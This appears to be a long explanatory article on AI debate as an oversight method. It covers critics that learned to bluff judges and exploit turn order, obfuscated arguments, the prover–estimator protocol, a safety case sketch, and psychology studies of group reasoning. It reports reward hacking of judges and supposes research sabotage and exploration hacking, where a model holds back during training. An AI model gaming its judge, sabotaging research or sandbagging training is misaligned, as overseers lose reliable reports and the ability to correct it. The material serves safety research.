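Kenton and colleagues compare their study with a concurrent project whose conclusion about judge hacking was more pessimistic. That team trained Qwen3-30B as both proposer and critic on the harder competition problems from the MATH dataset. The judge was Llama 3.1 8B, a much weaker model. In one version the debate ended after a single critique, and in another the proposer replied and the critic then made a final statement.

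With the Llama judge, both versions of debate produced proposers that were more accurate than those trained with the judge alone but less accurate than those trained with the true answers. The results come from a single random seed, and the team put more work into the prompts for debate than into those for the baseline.

About 50 steps into training the longer version, the judge became much less accurate, mainly because it rejected more and more correct solutions. The critic had learned to condemn every solution in harsh, emphatic language, often calling it incomplete or inadequate as a proof without identifying an error. It also learned to exploit the order of turns by agreeing in its first statement that the solution seemed correct, then declaring it wrong in its last, when the proposer could no longer reply.

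The team repeated the experiment with Qwen3-30B as the judge too. This judge was almost perfect at the start, but it also began to reject more correct solutions, though more slowly. One model now played all three roles, so differences in capability between the debaters, or between them and the judge, could not explain the decline. The roles were still unequal, because the critic earned its reward only for rejections and spoke last.

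The proposer kept improving even as the judge got worse, because training compares solutions with one another. For each problem, the team had the model produce eight solutions and compared each one's reward with the average for all eight. Suppose the critic is so persuasive that six of the solutions earn 0.1 and the two best earn 0.3. The average is 0.15, so training still favours the two best, even though the judge has rejected nearly everything. The proposer can keep improving as long as the judge tends to reject correct solutions a little less often than wrong ones.

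### Why the two teams disagree about judge hacking

Both teams measured how well the judge's verdicts matched the truth, so their disagreement doesn't come from different definitions of hacking. Kenton and colleagues attribute it partly to the choice of problems. The Qwen model could already solve most of the MATH questions and judge solutions well, which they think led the other team to weaken it by limiting its reasoning to 768 tokens, or several hundred words. When most solutions are correct, a critic finds few real mistakes and has to attack correct work to get any reward.

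This explanation is incomplete. The Llama judge was far from perfect, so a useful critic could have helped it, but it was hacked sooner than the Qwen judge. Word limits probably matter more. Kenton and colleagues' critics took over the debate until the team limited them to 150 words, while the other team's critics could write several times as much. The main difference is that Kenton and colleagues report results from after they found a way to restrain the critic, while the other team reports results from before it had found one.

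The stronger judge in the DeepMind study probably helped too. When Kenton and colleagues weakened that judge, the critic's bluffs also misled it, even with the word limits. Carro and colleagues cite both projects and conclude that preventing debaters from exploiting the judge remains an open problem.

### Does the critic need training?

If training teaches the critic to bluff, a developer might prefer to freeze the critic and train only the proposer. Kenton and colleagues tried this in preliminary runs and found that the results were either similar to or worse than those with no critic. They conclude that the critic has to train alongside the proposer.

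They give few details of these runs and do not establish the cause, but their other findings suggest one. When the critic and judge are both frozen, the proposer can practise against the same test throughout training. Kenton and colleagues suspect that strong optimisation against any fixed source of reward will eventually find its flaws. A critic that keeps learning can adapt when the proposer finds a flaw to exploit.

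Such tricks also seem to carry over between problems more easily than mathematical skill does, because a phrase that impresses the judge works on more questions than a method for counting letters on a pile. When Kenton and colleagues cut the training data to a fifth of its size, models trained on the true answers did noticeably worse on new problems, but models trained by the judge were almost as good as before at winning its approval on them.

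Arcadia Alignment reached a different result about the critic with its imitation of training, in which adding an ordinary critic reduced judge hacking but selecting the most effective critiques made no measurable difference. The group used best-of-N sampling. If a model has written N solutions, and k is a solution's rank from worst to best, choosing the best of n random draws selects that solution with probability

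(k/N)^n − ((k − 1)/N)^n

With 50 solutions, the judge's favourite has a 2% chance of selection when n is 1 and an 18% chance when n is 10. Raising n therefore simulates a proposer under growing pressure to please the judge. The group did the same for critiques, selecting those that most reduced the judge's confidence in a solution. It then scored each solution by how well it survived these critiques. The group could then increase the pressure on either side alone, which is difficult in real training.

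A stronger critic helped on five of the ten programming problems, where the best critiques contained a specific input that made the program fail. On another problem, no critique contained such an input, and selecting the most persuasive critiques made the results worse. Selecting for persuasion could not yield better critiques than the critic was able to write.

One of the helpful critiques also shows how little the judge checked. The problem was to find the average number of random moves needed to visit every point of a branching network. For a walk that starts at a centre joined to two other points, the proposed formula gives 6. An ordinary critique also calculated the true value as 6 and said that the formula matched by accident. The judge gave the solution a 59% chance of being right. When the strongest critique claimed that the true value was 4, the judge's estimate fell to zero. The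 true value is 5: one move to the first point, one back to the centre, and an average of three more to reach the second. The strongest critique was right that the formula fails, but it received the highest possible score despite its wrong arithmetic.

In a follow-up analysis posted with Arcadia Alignment's results, extra critiques helped mainly when the judge's scores were averaged over many ordinary critiques. Searching for the most damaging critique added little, except on programming problems with a rebuttal. Averaging reduces noise in the judge's score and doesn't require an adversary.

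This does not refute the case for training the critic. Best-of-N selection only chooses among solutions the model would have written anyway, so the proposer cannot develop a new trick and use it on every problem. A frozen critic would be most likely to miss that kind of trick. Arcadia Alignment acknowledges this limit and says its experiment may not have put enough pressure on the proposer for a stronger critic to matter. The frozen critic's success on a few selected samples is compatible with its failure over a long training run, but nobody has yet run both tests on the same models and problems.

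### Repairs that change the rules

The team behind the Qwen experiments suggests having both sides write their final statements at the same time, so that the critic no longer has the last word. Arnesen and colleagues trained debaters with simultaneous speeches on questions about hidden texts, and Elasky and colleagues used the same format without training the debaters. Neither study tested whether simultaneous speeches restrain a critic rewarded for getting solutions rejected.

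Simultaneous statements would probably help only in part. A critic could still agree at first and save its attack for the final statement, when the proposer, writing at the same time, could not answer it. To prevent this, the judge would have to disregard objections that first appear at the end. The critic could also still read the solution before choosing its first objection, and Kenton and colleagues attribute the critic's advantage to this.

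The same team proposes a large penalty for the critic whenever the proposer shows that a criticism is unfounded, but it is hard to decide when the proposer has shown this. If the judge decides, the penalty depends on the same judgement that the critic has learned to manipulate, and a persuasive proposer could get valid criticisms punished. The idea is easier to apply where something other than the judge can check the criticism. Researchers have trained critics to name one fact or test case on which an answer should fail, which an external validator then checks. The critic gets a reward of 1 if the answer fails and 0 if it does not, so it gains nothing by bluffing. But tasks that allow such a check have less need of a judge.

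Allowing draws would let a critic accept a correct solution without losing. Kenton and colleagues found in preliminary runs that debates with draws did no better than the baseline, but they do not explain why. Agreement could be rewarded in many other ways, including the scheme that Elasky and colleagues plan to test.

Another option is to give each role its own weights. Kenton and colleagues point out that the two roles may interfere with each other's learning when they share a model, and that separating them would double the memory required. Separate weights would keep the critic's bluffing out of the model that the developer deploys, but the debaters would no longer be guaranteed to be equally capable, because two models trained separately can improve at different speeds.

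Researchers have also begun to train debaters under protocols that divide the work differently. In *When Debate Fails*, Guan and Hou trained debaters using prover–estimator debate and found that the incentives could go wrong even though they had matched the rewards to the theory.

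## False arguments that neither of two equal debaters can refute

Even when two debaters are equally capable, a dishonest one can sometimes build an argument so long that its opponent knows the conclusion is false but cannot say which step fails. These obfuscated arguments were first a problem in debates between people, and prover–estimator debate is an attempt to fix it.

*Debate update* (Barnes and Christiano, 2020) described experiments in which people debated physics questions before judges who knew little physics. Whenever dishonest debaters found a loophole, the researchers changed the rules. For example, when debaters gave evasive answers, the researchers required them to list specific claims, one of which the debate would then pursue. But they had no fix for obfuscated arguments.

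A simple example from logic shows how to build a false argument that neither debater can refute. Suppose Alice has to defend a false statement, F, against Bob. She picks another statement, A, that both debaters think is as likely to be true as false, and makes two claims: A is true, and if A is true then F is true. Exactly one of these claims is false. If A is true, the second claim is false because F is false. If A is false, the first claim is false, and the second counts as true in logic because its condition isn't met. To say which claim is false, Bob would have to know whether A is true.

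Alice can split each claim again in the same way, using new statements that neither debater is sure about. After seven rounds, her argument has 128 steps. One step is false, and it is equally likely to be any of them.

In the physics debates, the dishonest debater looked for a claim that would probably be true if their answer were right and had about a 50% chance of being true if it were wrong. The debater argued for that claim, then repeated the process for the claims supporting it. As far as Barnes and Christiano could tell, this was possible for every physics question they had been studying, including problems about icebergs and about a ball on a string.

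### One false step in a hundred

Suppose Alice's argument has 100 plausible steps, one of which is false, and Bob must name the false step to win. He succeeds 1% of the time if he can only guess, and 10% of the time if he can narrow the search to ten steps. A judge who checks 20 steps at random will miss the flaw in 80% of debates.

If the judge sides with Alice whenever Bob insists that her long argument contains a mistake but can't find it, obfuscated arguments win 99% of the time. If the judge sides with Bob instead, correct arguments of the same length lose, because a dishonest Bob can make the same claim about them.

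Checking individual steps hardly distinguishes a correct 100-step argument from a dishonest one with a single false step, because the other 99 steps are right. The judge's own mistakes make it harder, since a judge who wrongly rejects 1% of true statements would reject at least one step in 63% of correct 100-step arguments. In the honest physics arguments that Barnes and Christiano published, the judge often had to be at least 99% confident about a single statement to favour the honest side, which they thought was probably unreasonable to expect.

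### Why equal ability does not help

Neither Alice nor Bob knows where the flaw is. Alice can build her argument from uncertain claims without knowing which one is false, but Bob has to identify the false one to refute her. His task is therefore harder, even if they are equally good at both tasks. If Alice had a 1% chance of finding the flaw and Bob had a 2% chance, he would still fail 98% of the time.

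An extreme case comes from cryptography. RSA-2048 is a 617-digit number made by multiplying two large primes. A quick test shows that it is not prime, but no known method can find its factors in a reasonable time. Suppose Alice claims that it is prime and splits this into two claims, that it has no prime factor below some number X and that it has none above X. Bob knows from the test that at least one of these is false, but if he could reliably say which, he could factor the number, which neither a copy of Alice nor a considerably more capable model could do.

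Barnes and Christiano don't expect this argument to defeat debate in practice. Bob could explain to the judge that factoring is much harder than checking the proof behind the test, so his failure to find a factor means little. They worry more about subjects where an expert distrusts an argument because of experience with many similar problems, but can't turn that experience into reasons a layperson could check. Two equally skilled debaters may then both sense that something is wrong without being able to show the judge.

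One commenter on their post summarised the finding as an expert making an argument whose faulty part "an equally competent expert can't identify". The reply accepted the summary, but said that nobody had systematically tested whether other experts could find the flaws. The evidence is therefore a set of worked cases, with no measured failure rate. Later experiments with language models provide little evidence about the problem, because most of those debates lasted only a few short turns, which leaves little room for this kind of argument.

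The finding limits how far the 2018 complexity result applies, because that result assumed debaters with unlimited computation, who could always find the flaw. Barnes and Christiano concluded that when debaters have limited computation, a judge can trust only arguments that the debaters have the resources to check. These include arguments short enough to search in full and arguments that would be wrong only if they contained many flaws. Two later protocols build on these two possibilities.

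### Writing out every step

Doubly-efficient debate, which Brown-Cohen and colleagues proposed in 2023, makes the debater write out the whole argument. The question comes with a procedure for answering it, such as a plan for reviewing the medical literature. Some steps are mechanical and others need human judgement. The simplest version works as follows:

1. Alice carries out the procedure and writes down the result of every step.
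2. Bob carries it out too, and points to a step that he says Alice got wrong.
3. The judge checks only that step, using the earlier results it depends on. Alice wins if it is correct, and Bob wins if it is not.

If Alice's final answer is wrong, at least one of her steps is wrong, and Bob can find it by comparing her record with his own. He has no error to find if all her steps are correct. The argument can be long, but checking a step never requires solving a difficult problem, because each step follows from earlier ones by a rule that Bob can apply himself.

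Extra computation therefore does not help the liar. Alice could search every possible false record for the most convincing one, but each would still contain a step that fails the check, and Bob does not have to repeat her search. If the procedure takes T steps, the honest debater needs time proportional to T log T, which is about 20 million operations for a million steps, ignoring constant factors. The number of human judgements does not grow with T.

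People disagree about many judgements, so Brown-Cohen and colleagues also designed a version in which Alice predicts how people would vote. In their example, a researcher asks whether caffeine helps college students learn. The plan says to leave out studies with clear methodological flaws. Alice drops one study and estimates that 75% of people would agree it has such a flaw. If Bob challenges her, human raters vote on the question, and Alice wins if the share who agree is close enough to 75%.

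Small errors in these predictions could add up over a long procedure, so this version works only if errors of at most δ in each prediction change the probability of a given final answer by less than Kδ, where K is a fixed number. An average of many people's answers easily meets this condition because an error about one person barely changes it, but a procedure that checks whether an even or odd number of people said yes does not, since one changed answer reverses the result.

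With this condition, the honest debater wins at least 60% of the time, and repeating the debate and taking the majority verdict makes the result more reliable. The number of human judgements depends on K and not on T, but it can be impractically large. For K = 1, the published formula gives about 20 million judgements of the disputed step. Proofs like this usually establish that a fixed number exists without minimizing it.

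### Which inequality this protocol tolerates

The honest debater can have far less computing power than the liar, but the guarantee holds only if the honest debater has enough to carry out the entire procedure and predict human judgements accurately. If Bob can check only 500,000 of a million steps, and the single error is equally likely to be in any of them, he will miss it half the time, even if Alice is no more capable than he is. Either debater might have the correct answer, so both need this much computing power.

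The protocol also does not protect against judges who make the same mistake every time. The theorems treat human judgement as the standard of correctness, and Brown-Cohen and colleagues leave open how to handle a judge who is wrong about some set of questions.

The protocol covers questions whose answers someone could in principle verify by reading a complete written argument, such as whether every clause of a contract does what the client wants. Answers fall outside it when a model reaches them through short reasoning but the human-readable version would be too long to write. *Debate, Oracles, and Obfuscated Arguments*, a post from 2024, explains how this can happen even when the length of the human-readable version is only polynomial in the length of the model's reasoning. If the relationship is cubic, a thousand steps become a billion. The debaters would then have to explore only part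 of the argument, choosing one branch at each stage, which makes obfuscated arguments possible again.

### Betting against an estimator

Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues (2025), in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate*, keep the branching argument but no longer ask Bob to find the flaw. Alice becomes the prover, who breaks a claim into parts. Bob becomes the estimator, who only says how likely each part is to be true. A debate runs as follows:

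1. Alice answers a yes-or-no question, and Bob gives a probability that the answer is yes.
2. Alice says whether Bob's probability is too low, too high or about right. She then splits the question into a few subclaims.
3. Bob gives probabilities for the subclaims, including how they depend on one another. He can say, for instance, that exactly one of them is false.
4. Software randomly marks each subclaim true or false according to Bob's probabilities, and works out what those values would imply for the original question. If Alice was right about the direction of Bob's error, she wins points in proportion to its size. If she was wrong, she loses them.
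5. Alice chooses one subclaim to pursue, and the process repeats with Bob's probability for that subclaim as the figure she bets against.
6. In the last round, a human judgement replaces Bob's probabilities, and the two settle the final bet against it.

Bob loses whatever Alice wins. Alice also gets a small reward at the start if an answer drawn at random using Bob's first probability matches hers. When Bob's estimates are good, this is her only reliable source of reward, and she gets more of it by answering correctly.

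Suppose Alice defends a false claim by splitting it into ten subclaims that must all be true for it to hold. One is false, and neither debater knows which. Bob says that exactly one is false and that each is equally likely to be the false one. He therefore gives the original claim a probability of zero and each subclaim 90%. These probabilities are consistent, so Alice gains nothing by comparing them.

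She then picks a subclaim for the judge to check and bets that 90% is too low. Nine times out of ten the subclaim is true, and she wins 0.1. One time in ten it is false, and she loses 0.9:

0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9 = 0

Betting that 90% is too high also earns Alice zero on average. Under the earlier rules, Bob would have had to name the false subclaim, and Alice would have won 90% of the time. Now the debaters' shared ignorance doesn't help her, and she can profit only if she knows something about the flaw's location that Bob's probabilities leave out.

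The same reasoning applies to Alice's claim that RSA-2048 is prime. Bob runs the quick primality test, learns that a factor exists, and assigns a small probability to each range where it might be. Alice cannot show that any of his estimates is unreasonable without finding the factor herself.

### When small doubts defeat a correct argument

Bob can also use the same estimates to argue against a true claim. Suppose all ten subclaims are true, but Bob says that exactly one is false and gives each a 90% chance of being true. He is completely wrong about the original claim, but only ten percentage points off on each subclaim. If Alice splits her chosen subclaim into ten more, Bob can divide the 10% chance of an error among them and be off by only one point on each. After three levels, the judge may see an error of only a tenth of a point.

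Brown-Cohen and colleagues therefore require the honest argument to be stable. Suppose each subclaim's estimated truth value is wrong with a probability of at most ε, in any combination. The argument is ρ-stable if the main claim then comes out wrong with a probability of at most

ρ × ε

A lower ρ means a sturdier argument. The argument with ten subclaims that must all be true has ρ = 10, since a 10% chance of error in each can add up to a 100% chance that the conclusion fails.

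In the paper's example, the question is whether most studies support a drug. Suppose 40 of 60 do. To remove the majority, critics would have to overturn ten of the 40. If those ten are chosen at random, each supporting study has a 25% chance of being overturned, and the conclusion is certain to fail. The argument therefore has ρ = 4.

The protocol multiplies the stakes by ρ each round, so that Bob loses more when a small error is exposed late than he gained by lying earlier. The first reward, which Alice gets for a correct answer, therefore has to be small. With d rounds of splitting, an honest Alice can count on at least 1/ρ^(d+1) points, and a developer needs on the order of ρ^d debates to get much training signal.

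If an argument has three levels and each claim depends on ten subclaims that must all be true, ρ^d comes to 1,000 debates. The argument also has 1,000 statements at the bottom, so the protocol would save nothing over random checking. If each claim instead rests on three true pieces of evidence, any two of which are enough, ρ is 1.5. An argument with six levels then has 729 statements at the bottom, but ρ^d is only about 11.

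The protocol can stop false arguments from winning without stability, but it rewards a correct argument only if that argument is stable, because it can't tell obfuscated arguments from correct ones that are just as fragile. If Alice knows the right answer but can support it only with a fragile argument, she loses, and the developer gets no useful answer. This is a serious limit in mathematics, where one bad step can ruin a proof. Brown-Cohen and colleagues suggest checking mathematical claims by computer and keeping debate for conclusions that rest on many imprecise pieces of evidence.

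The stability condition is also easy to define incorrectly. An earlier version of the paper defined it in terms of conditional probabilities, which invalidated the main theorem. Three researchers who later joined as authors found and fixed the mistake, and the corrected version appeared in July 2026.

### How much more computation the estimator needs

Under the theorem, an honest prover with a stable argument does well against an estimator of any size, provided the prover can correctly answer every subclaim that might come up. But an honest estimator has a guarantee only if its computing power exceeds the prover's by some factor. The table compares these guarantees with those of doubly-efficient debate.

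| Honest player | Opponent it can handle | What it needs |
|---|---|---|
| Either debater, doubly-efficient debate | One with unlimited computation | Enough computation to carry out the whole written argument |
| Prover, prover–estimator debate | One with unlimited computation | A stable argument and correct answers to all its subclaims |
| Estimator, prover–estimator debate | One with less computation than itself | A multiple of the prover's computation |

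The proof constructs Bob, the estimator, using Alice, the prover. Bob starts by treating every combination of true and false subclaims as equally likely. Whenever Alice has a strategy that can tell his probabilities from the truth, the construction uses that strategy to correct them. It stops when none of her strategies can tell the two apart by more than a small margin. Bob is then a small program that can consult Alice at every step, so he needs her abilities plus some extra computation.

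Brown-Cohen and colleagues describe the computation he needs as comparable to Alice's, but the multiple depends heavily on the number of subclaims, q. Their bound on the size of Bob's program grows with

q × 2^(3q) × n × d² / η²

Here n is the length of the question, d is again the number of rounds of splitting, and η is the average reward that Alice may still gain unfairly. The part that depends on q is 1,536 for three subclaims and about 11 billion for ten, so Alice must split each claim into only a few parts. Even for the sturdy argument with three pieces of evidence at each of six levels, the bound for guaranteeing correct answers at least 75% of the time is about six billion times n, ignoring constant factors. This is an upper limit from a proof, and a trained estimator might need far less.

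The proof shows that a good enough estimator exists, but training still has to find one. The corrections in the proof require comparing Bob's probabilities with the true answers, which a developer does not have.

The theorem requires an estimator that has adapted to the current prover, so two copies of a model with equal time and training do not meet its conditions. For practical experiments, Brown-Cohen and colleagues recommend updating the estimator several times for each prover update, so that the prover always trains against an opponent that has learned to answer its latest strategy.

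### A trial with small language models

Guan and Hou followed this advice in their 2026 experiment. The prover and estimator began as copies of Llama-3.2-1B, a language model with one billion parameters, and were then trained separately. The questions came from QuALITY, the reading-comprehension set used in many of the earlier experiments. Each debate began with the claim that a particular answer was correct, and both players could read the passage. At the end of each debate, GPT-5-mini or Gemini Flash 2.0 checked the last subclaim several times, and the majority verdict was used.

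In each of up to 100 rounds, the estimator trained to bring its probabilities closer to the checkers' verdicts. Its training used the Brier score, the squared difference between a probability and the outcome. Lower scores are better, and always answering 50% gives a score of 0.25. The prover trained every fifth round to earn more reward.

Neither the estimator nor the prover clearly learned. The estimator's score fluctuated throughout training, and its accuracy stayed at around 60%. The prover's average reward was mostly negative, and its outputs hardly differed from those of the original model. In a sample debate with a three-billion-parameter model, the prover's subclaims drifted from the claim they were supposed to support, and the estimator answered close to 50% every time.

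Guan and Hou attribute the failure to a mismatch between incentives and optimisation. In their view, a game can reward honesty in theory without giving a model a signal it can learn from. They argue that scale alone does not explain the failure, because models with three and eight billion parameters did no better.

The results don't settle this. All three models are small, and the eight-billion-parameter run took four days to complete 120 rounds. If a prover cannot write relevant subclaims, the estimator has nothing sensible to judge, whatever the incentives are. The paper also says that the models learned to exploit the estimator's weaknesses, but the prover barely changed during training, so the evidence for that is weak.

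The trial also departed from the theory by training the estimator on the checkers' labels instead of on the points it won or lost against the prover. Both players were equally capable at the start, but neither was capable enough for the task. Guan and Hou acknowledge that their models were small, their debates were shallow, and they never tested obfuscated arguments. They recommend first making the checkers' verdicts reliable, then training the estimator by itself, and only then training both players together. The experiment shows that the protocol is hard to train, but whether it stops obfuscation still has to be tested by following these steps with stronger models.

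### What a safety case would have to assume

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe to use in a particular setting. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, worked out what one might look like for an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. The danger they consider is that the agent sabotages the research, for example by reporting false results. Their argument makes four claims:

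1. The agent has learned to play the debate game well.
2. Playing the game well means giving correct answers in all but a small share of cases.
3. The share of errors stays small once the company starts using the agent.
4. The setting can tolerate that many errors.

The third claim relies on continuing to train the agent through debate while it works, and the fourth on keeping it in a data centre with no outside connection. Developers would send it a question, let it work for perhaps 12 hours, receive something like a research paper, and reset the data centre. Before using the paper, they would run several debates about whether it is sound and accept it only if it passed every one. If each debate had a 10% chance of missing a false result, and the misses were independent, three debates would let through one false result in a thousand. If the debates all missed the same errors, running three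 would catch no more false results than running one.

Most of the assumptions about the debaters' abilities fall under the first two claims. The first requires that some pair of models can play the game well, and that the estimator needs only a polynomial factor more computation than the prover. Ordinary training must also be able to find such a pair. Buhl and colleagues have only weak evidence for this, partly because a model may know something from experience that it could justify only with an enormous step-by-step argument.

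The second claim requires that obfuscated arguments lose. The case relies on prover–estimator debate for this, so it depends on the stability condition. It also requires human judgements without large systematic errors, which improving the debaters cannot ensure.

A debater's ability matters only if the debater uses it. In exploration hacking, a model avoids trying a strategy during training so that training cannot reinforce it. For instance, it might never raise a strong objection, to keep people from learning about it. Two copies of one model could both hold back for the same reason, and their debates would still look evenly matched.

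Buhl and colleagues suggest, as one test, freezing the prover and continuing to train the estimator against it. If the prover's reward does not fall much, this is some evidence that the prover was not holding back. They don't yet know how to get a reliable guarantee, and call this a major gap in the case. They do not think anyone can currently use the sketch to make a strong argument that a system is safe.

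## People who argue with an equal compared with people who think alone

Long before anyone proposed debate for AI, psychologists were studying whether people reason better when arguing with an equal. Their experiments usually compare people solving a problem alone with small groups of peers, such as students on the same course or children in the same school year. Researchers seldom measure how evenly matched the group members are, and there is usually no judge, because the people who argue also choose the answer. The results are therefore evidence about whether argument between equals leads to the truth, but only indirect evidence about whether a listener would recognise it.

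### The four-card problem

In 1966 the psychologist Peter Wason published a puzzle that looks easy but that most people get wrong. Four cards show A, K, 4 and 7. Each has a letter on one side and a number on the other. The task is to pick the cards one must turn over to test the rule that if a card has a vowel on one side, it has an even number on the other.

The answer is A and 7. An odd number behind the A would break the rule, and so would a vowel behind the 7. The K can't break it because the rule applies only to vowels, and the 4 can't because consonants can have even numbers too. Most people choose A and 4, or only A. They pick cards that match the wording of the rule and overlook the 7.

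David Moshman and Molly Geil gave the puzzle to 143 undergraduates in 1998. Only 9% of those who worked alone chose the right cards, compared with 75% of the 20 groups of five or six. Mercier, Trouche and colleagues found in *Experts and laymen grossly underestimate the benefits of argumentation for reasoning* that laypeople and even specialists expected discussion to help less than it does.

Perhaps each successful group had one member who could solve the puzzle alone and told the others the answer. If 10% of people can solve it, a group of five has about a 41% chance (1 − 0.9⁵) of including at least one solver. If 20% can, the chance is 67% for a group of five and 74% for a group of six. Even 74% is slightly below the groups' actual success rate, so some groups probably worked out an answer that no member could have found alone, though this is a guess because there were only 20 groups.

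### Whether the best argument wins or the most confident person

A group member who has solved the puzzle still has to persuade the others, and might do so just by sounding confident. Trouche, Sander and Mercier (2014) tested this in *Arguments, More Than Confidence, Explain the Good Performance of Reasoning Groups*. They used other problems with a tempting wrong answer. In one, Paul is looking at Linda, who is looking at Patrick. Paul is married and Patrick is not. The question is whether a married person is looking at an unmarried one.

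Most people reply that nobody can tell, because they don't know whether Linda is married. The right answer is yes. If she is married, she is looking at Patrick, who isn't. If she is unmarried, Paul, who is married, is looking at her.

The researchers had 215 people answer this question online and then read another participant's short argument against their answer. The argument did not indicate how confident its writer was. Of the 166 people who had given the usual wrong answer, 65 (39%) switched to the right one. None of the 19 who had understood the problem switched to the wrong answer. People who had been more confident in their wrong answer changed their minds about as often as the others (42% compared with 36%).

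The researchers ran a control experiment to check whether the wording of the argument was persuasive in itself. They changed the question to whether a married person is looking at another married person, which made the same argument invalid. Only one of the 26 people who had answered correctly changed her mind.

The researchers then tested live discussion, where confident people can sway others. They had 98 students answer alone and then agree on an answer in groups of three to five. The share of students with the right answer rose from 22% to 63%. In 11 groups, at least one student had understood the problem beforehand, and all 11 adopted that student's answer. In five of these groups, a single student persuaded classmates who all agreed on the same wrong answer. In four of the 11, the most confident member was not among the students who started with the right answer. Another three groups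 found the right answer even though every member had started out wrong.

The perfect record depends on leaving out a twelfth group, which had a member with the right answer but settled on a different one. The group argued that "married" and "not married" might not cover some people, such as widowers, and Trouche and colleagues judged this defensible.

The students also understood less than their agreement suggested. Of the 55 who ended up with the right answer, 31 could later solve two similar problems alone. The others may have accepted the answer without following the argument well enough to reuse it. A judge in an AI debate can also reach a correct verdict without fully following the argument.

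Hearing other people's reasons is much more useful than seeing only their answers. In *Argumentation and the Diffusion of Counter-Intuitive Beliefs*, Claidière, Trouche and Mercier gave larger groups a reasoning problem. The right answer spread when people could discuss the problem, but spread little or not at all when they could only show each other their answers.

### Two people who are both wrong

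Jean Piaget, a Swiss developmental psychologist, gave a reason for arguing with equals in particular. In *The Moral Judgment of the Child* (1932), he claimed that children tend to accept an adult's view because an adult holds it. Another child has no such authority, so the two children have to give reasons and work out why they disagree.

Willem Doise and Gabriel Mugny developed this idea in experiments in Geneva in the 1970s. In one task, children looked at a model village and rebuilt it on a base that faced another way. Young children often placed the houses as they appeared from their own seat, so children on opposite sides of the table made different mistakes. Pairs who disagreed in this way tended to make more progress than children who worked alone, even when neither child knew the right arrangement. They learned little if one child gave in.

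Another of the Geneva experiments suggests that disagreement may matter more than equal status. The experimenter slid one of two rods of equal length forward, and the child said it was now longer because it stuck out at the front. An adult then claimed the other rod was longer because it stuck out at the back. Children who heard this often improved, although the adult was just as wrong as they were.

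For *Two wrongs may make a right ... If they argue together!*, Schwarz, Neuman and Biezuner (2000) tested 30 low-achieving students, aged about 15, on comparing decimals and identified the rule behind each student's mistakes. One common mistake is to treat the digits after the point as a whole number, which makes 0.35 look larger than 0.4. Another is to assume that a shorter decimal is always larger, which makes 0.4 look larger than 0.65. A student who makes the first mistake will disagree with a student who makes the second about both comparisons, and each will be right about one.

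The students worked in pairs on a task designed to expose such conflicts. Two days later, they took a similar test alone. In all seven pairs whose members had different misconceptions, at least one student now answered correctly. The pairs who shared a misconception did not change. Four pairs combined a student who was wrong with one who was right, and only one of the four weaker students learned the correct rule.

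These numbers are very small, but a second study with 72 students confirmed the main effect. The students had to disagree, use different strategies and be able to test their ideas. They tested them with a calculator, which let them settle questions that neither student could have settled by argument alone. Two debaters who are both wrong have no such help unless the judge or a tool can check their claims.

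For AI debate, the pairs with the same misconception are the worrying ones, since two copies of one model tend to share their mistakes.

Trouche and colleagues also compared learning from peers with learning from an authority. They gave three arithmetic problems to 151 French ten-year-olds, who discussed two of them in groups and heard the experimenter explain the third. The children then tried to solve new versions alone. The table shows how many succeeded.

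| Problem | After an adult's explanation | After group discussion | After discussion, if a group member had the right answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 57% | 23% | 63% |
| B | 55% | 39% | 56% |
| C | 57% | 39% | 44% |

When a classmate had the right answer, children learned about as much from their group as from the adult, and none of the differences between the first and last columns is significant. The adult's advantage was always having the right answer, while many groups had nobody who did. The experiment supports Piaget's view that children can reason with their peers, but not the stronger claim that they learn better from equals. It also had no condition in which the adult was wrong, which is when deference would have done the most harm.

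Some years after the decimals study, there was still little evidence about learning from argument. Asterhan and Schwarz (2007) wrote that nobody had yet successfully tested its supposed benefits in a rigorous experiment.

### Why people judge other people's arguments more strictly

Hugo Mercier and Dan Sperber proposed an explanation for these results in 2011. In their argumentative theory of reasoning, people evolved the ability to reason so that they could persuade others and decide which of others' arguments to believe. Someone who wants to persuade has little use for reasons against their own view, and can start with a weak argument because a listener will soon object if it fails. The listener has to be stricter to avoid accepting something false.

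On this account, a person who thinks alone produces arguments that nobody examines properly. Mercier argued in a 2016 review that people get better results the more they disagree, because disagreement shifts their effort from producing arguments to evaluating them. In a 2018 interview with ProSocial World, he and Sperber said that people in groups still produce biased and lazy reasons, but that groups succeed because their members evaluate one another's reasons more objectively.

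Testing this requires keeping the argument the same and changing only whose argument people think it is. Trouche, Johansson and colleagues (2016), in *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning*, asked 237 people to solve five logic problems and give a reason for each answer. The researchers then showed them each problem again, with their earlier answer and a different answer and argument supposedly from another participant. For one problem, they presented the participant's real answer and argument as someone else's, and a different answer as the participant's own.

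Slightly under half of the participants did not notice that the argument was their own. Of these, 56% rejected the argument they had written a few minutes earlier. They rejected their arguments more often when the answer was invalid (66%) than when it was valid (41%), so they had some ability to tell good arguments from bad ones.

In a second experiment, 174 people also gave a quick answer before writing any arguments. Writing an argument seldom changed that first answer, and people were about as likely to abandon a right answer as a wrong one. When they later saw their own arguments presented as someone else's, they rejected 58% of them. They again rejected arguments for invalid answers clearly more often (69%) than arguments for valid ones (43%).

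Discover's *The Selective Laziness of Reasoning* pointed out a weakness in the experiment. The analysis leaves out everyone who noticed the swap, and those people had tended to do well on the problems. The remaining participants may have been paying less attention. Inattention alone would not make people reject bad arguments more often than good ones, but the swap could have. A participant who had answered wrongly now saw the valid answer labelled as their own, and may have kept it because it looked more plausible, without judging the argument against it.

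People can also be unfairly strict with an opponent's arguments. In a 1979 experiment, Charles Lord, Lee Ross and Mark Lepper showed supporters and opponents of the death penalty the same mixed evidence, and each side found more fault with the studies that challenged its view. Trouche and colleagues found no such resistance in their 2014 experiments. They suggest that the argument they used was so simple that people saw its point before they could think of objections. Few arguments about contested questions are that simple.

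Critics can accept all these findings and still reject the evolutionary story. People might have evolved to reason so that groups could learn more together, with persuasion as a side effect. Under either account, an opponent's usefulness depends on whether people examine an argument more carefully when they disagree with its conclusion, and the 2016 study attributes the effect to disagreement more than to authorship. If language models behave similarly, a copy told to attack an answer should check it more carefully than a copy asked to review it. The experiments with people cannot establish that, since a model may have learned its checking habits for different reasons.

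### When the right answer does not win

Moshman wrote in a later chapter that groups can also be less rational than their members. Patrick Laughlin, who studied group problem-solving for decades, explained much of the variation by how far a member can demonstrate the answer to the others. With Alan Ellis, he listed four conditions in 1986:

1. The group agrees on a system of concepts, such as arithmetic, within which the question has an answer.
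2. The group has enough information to find that answer.
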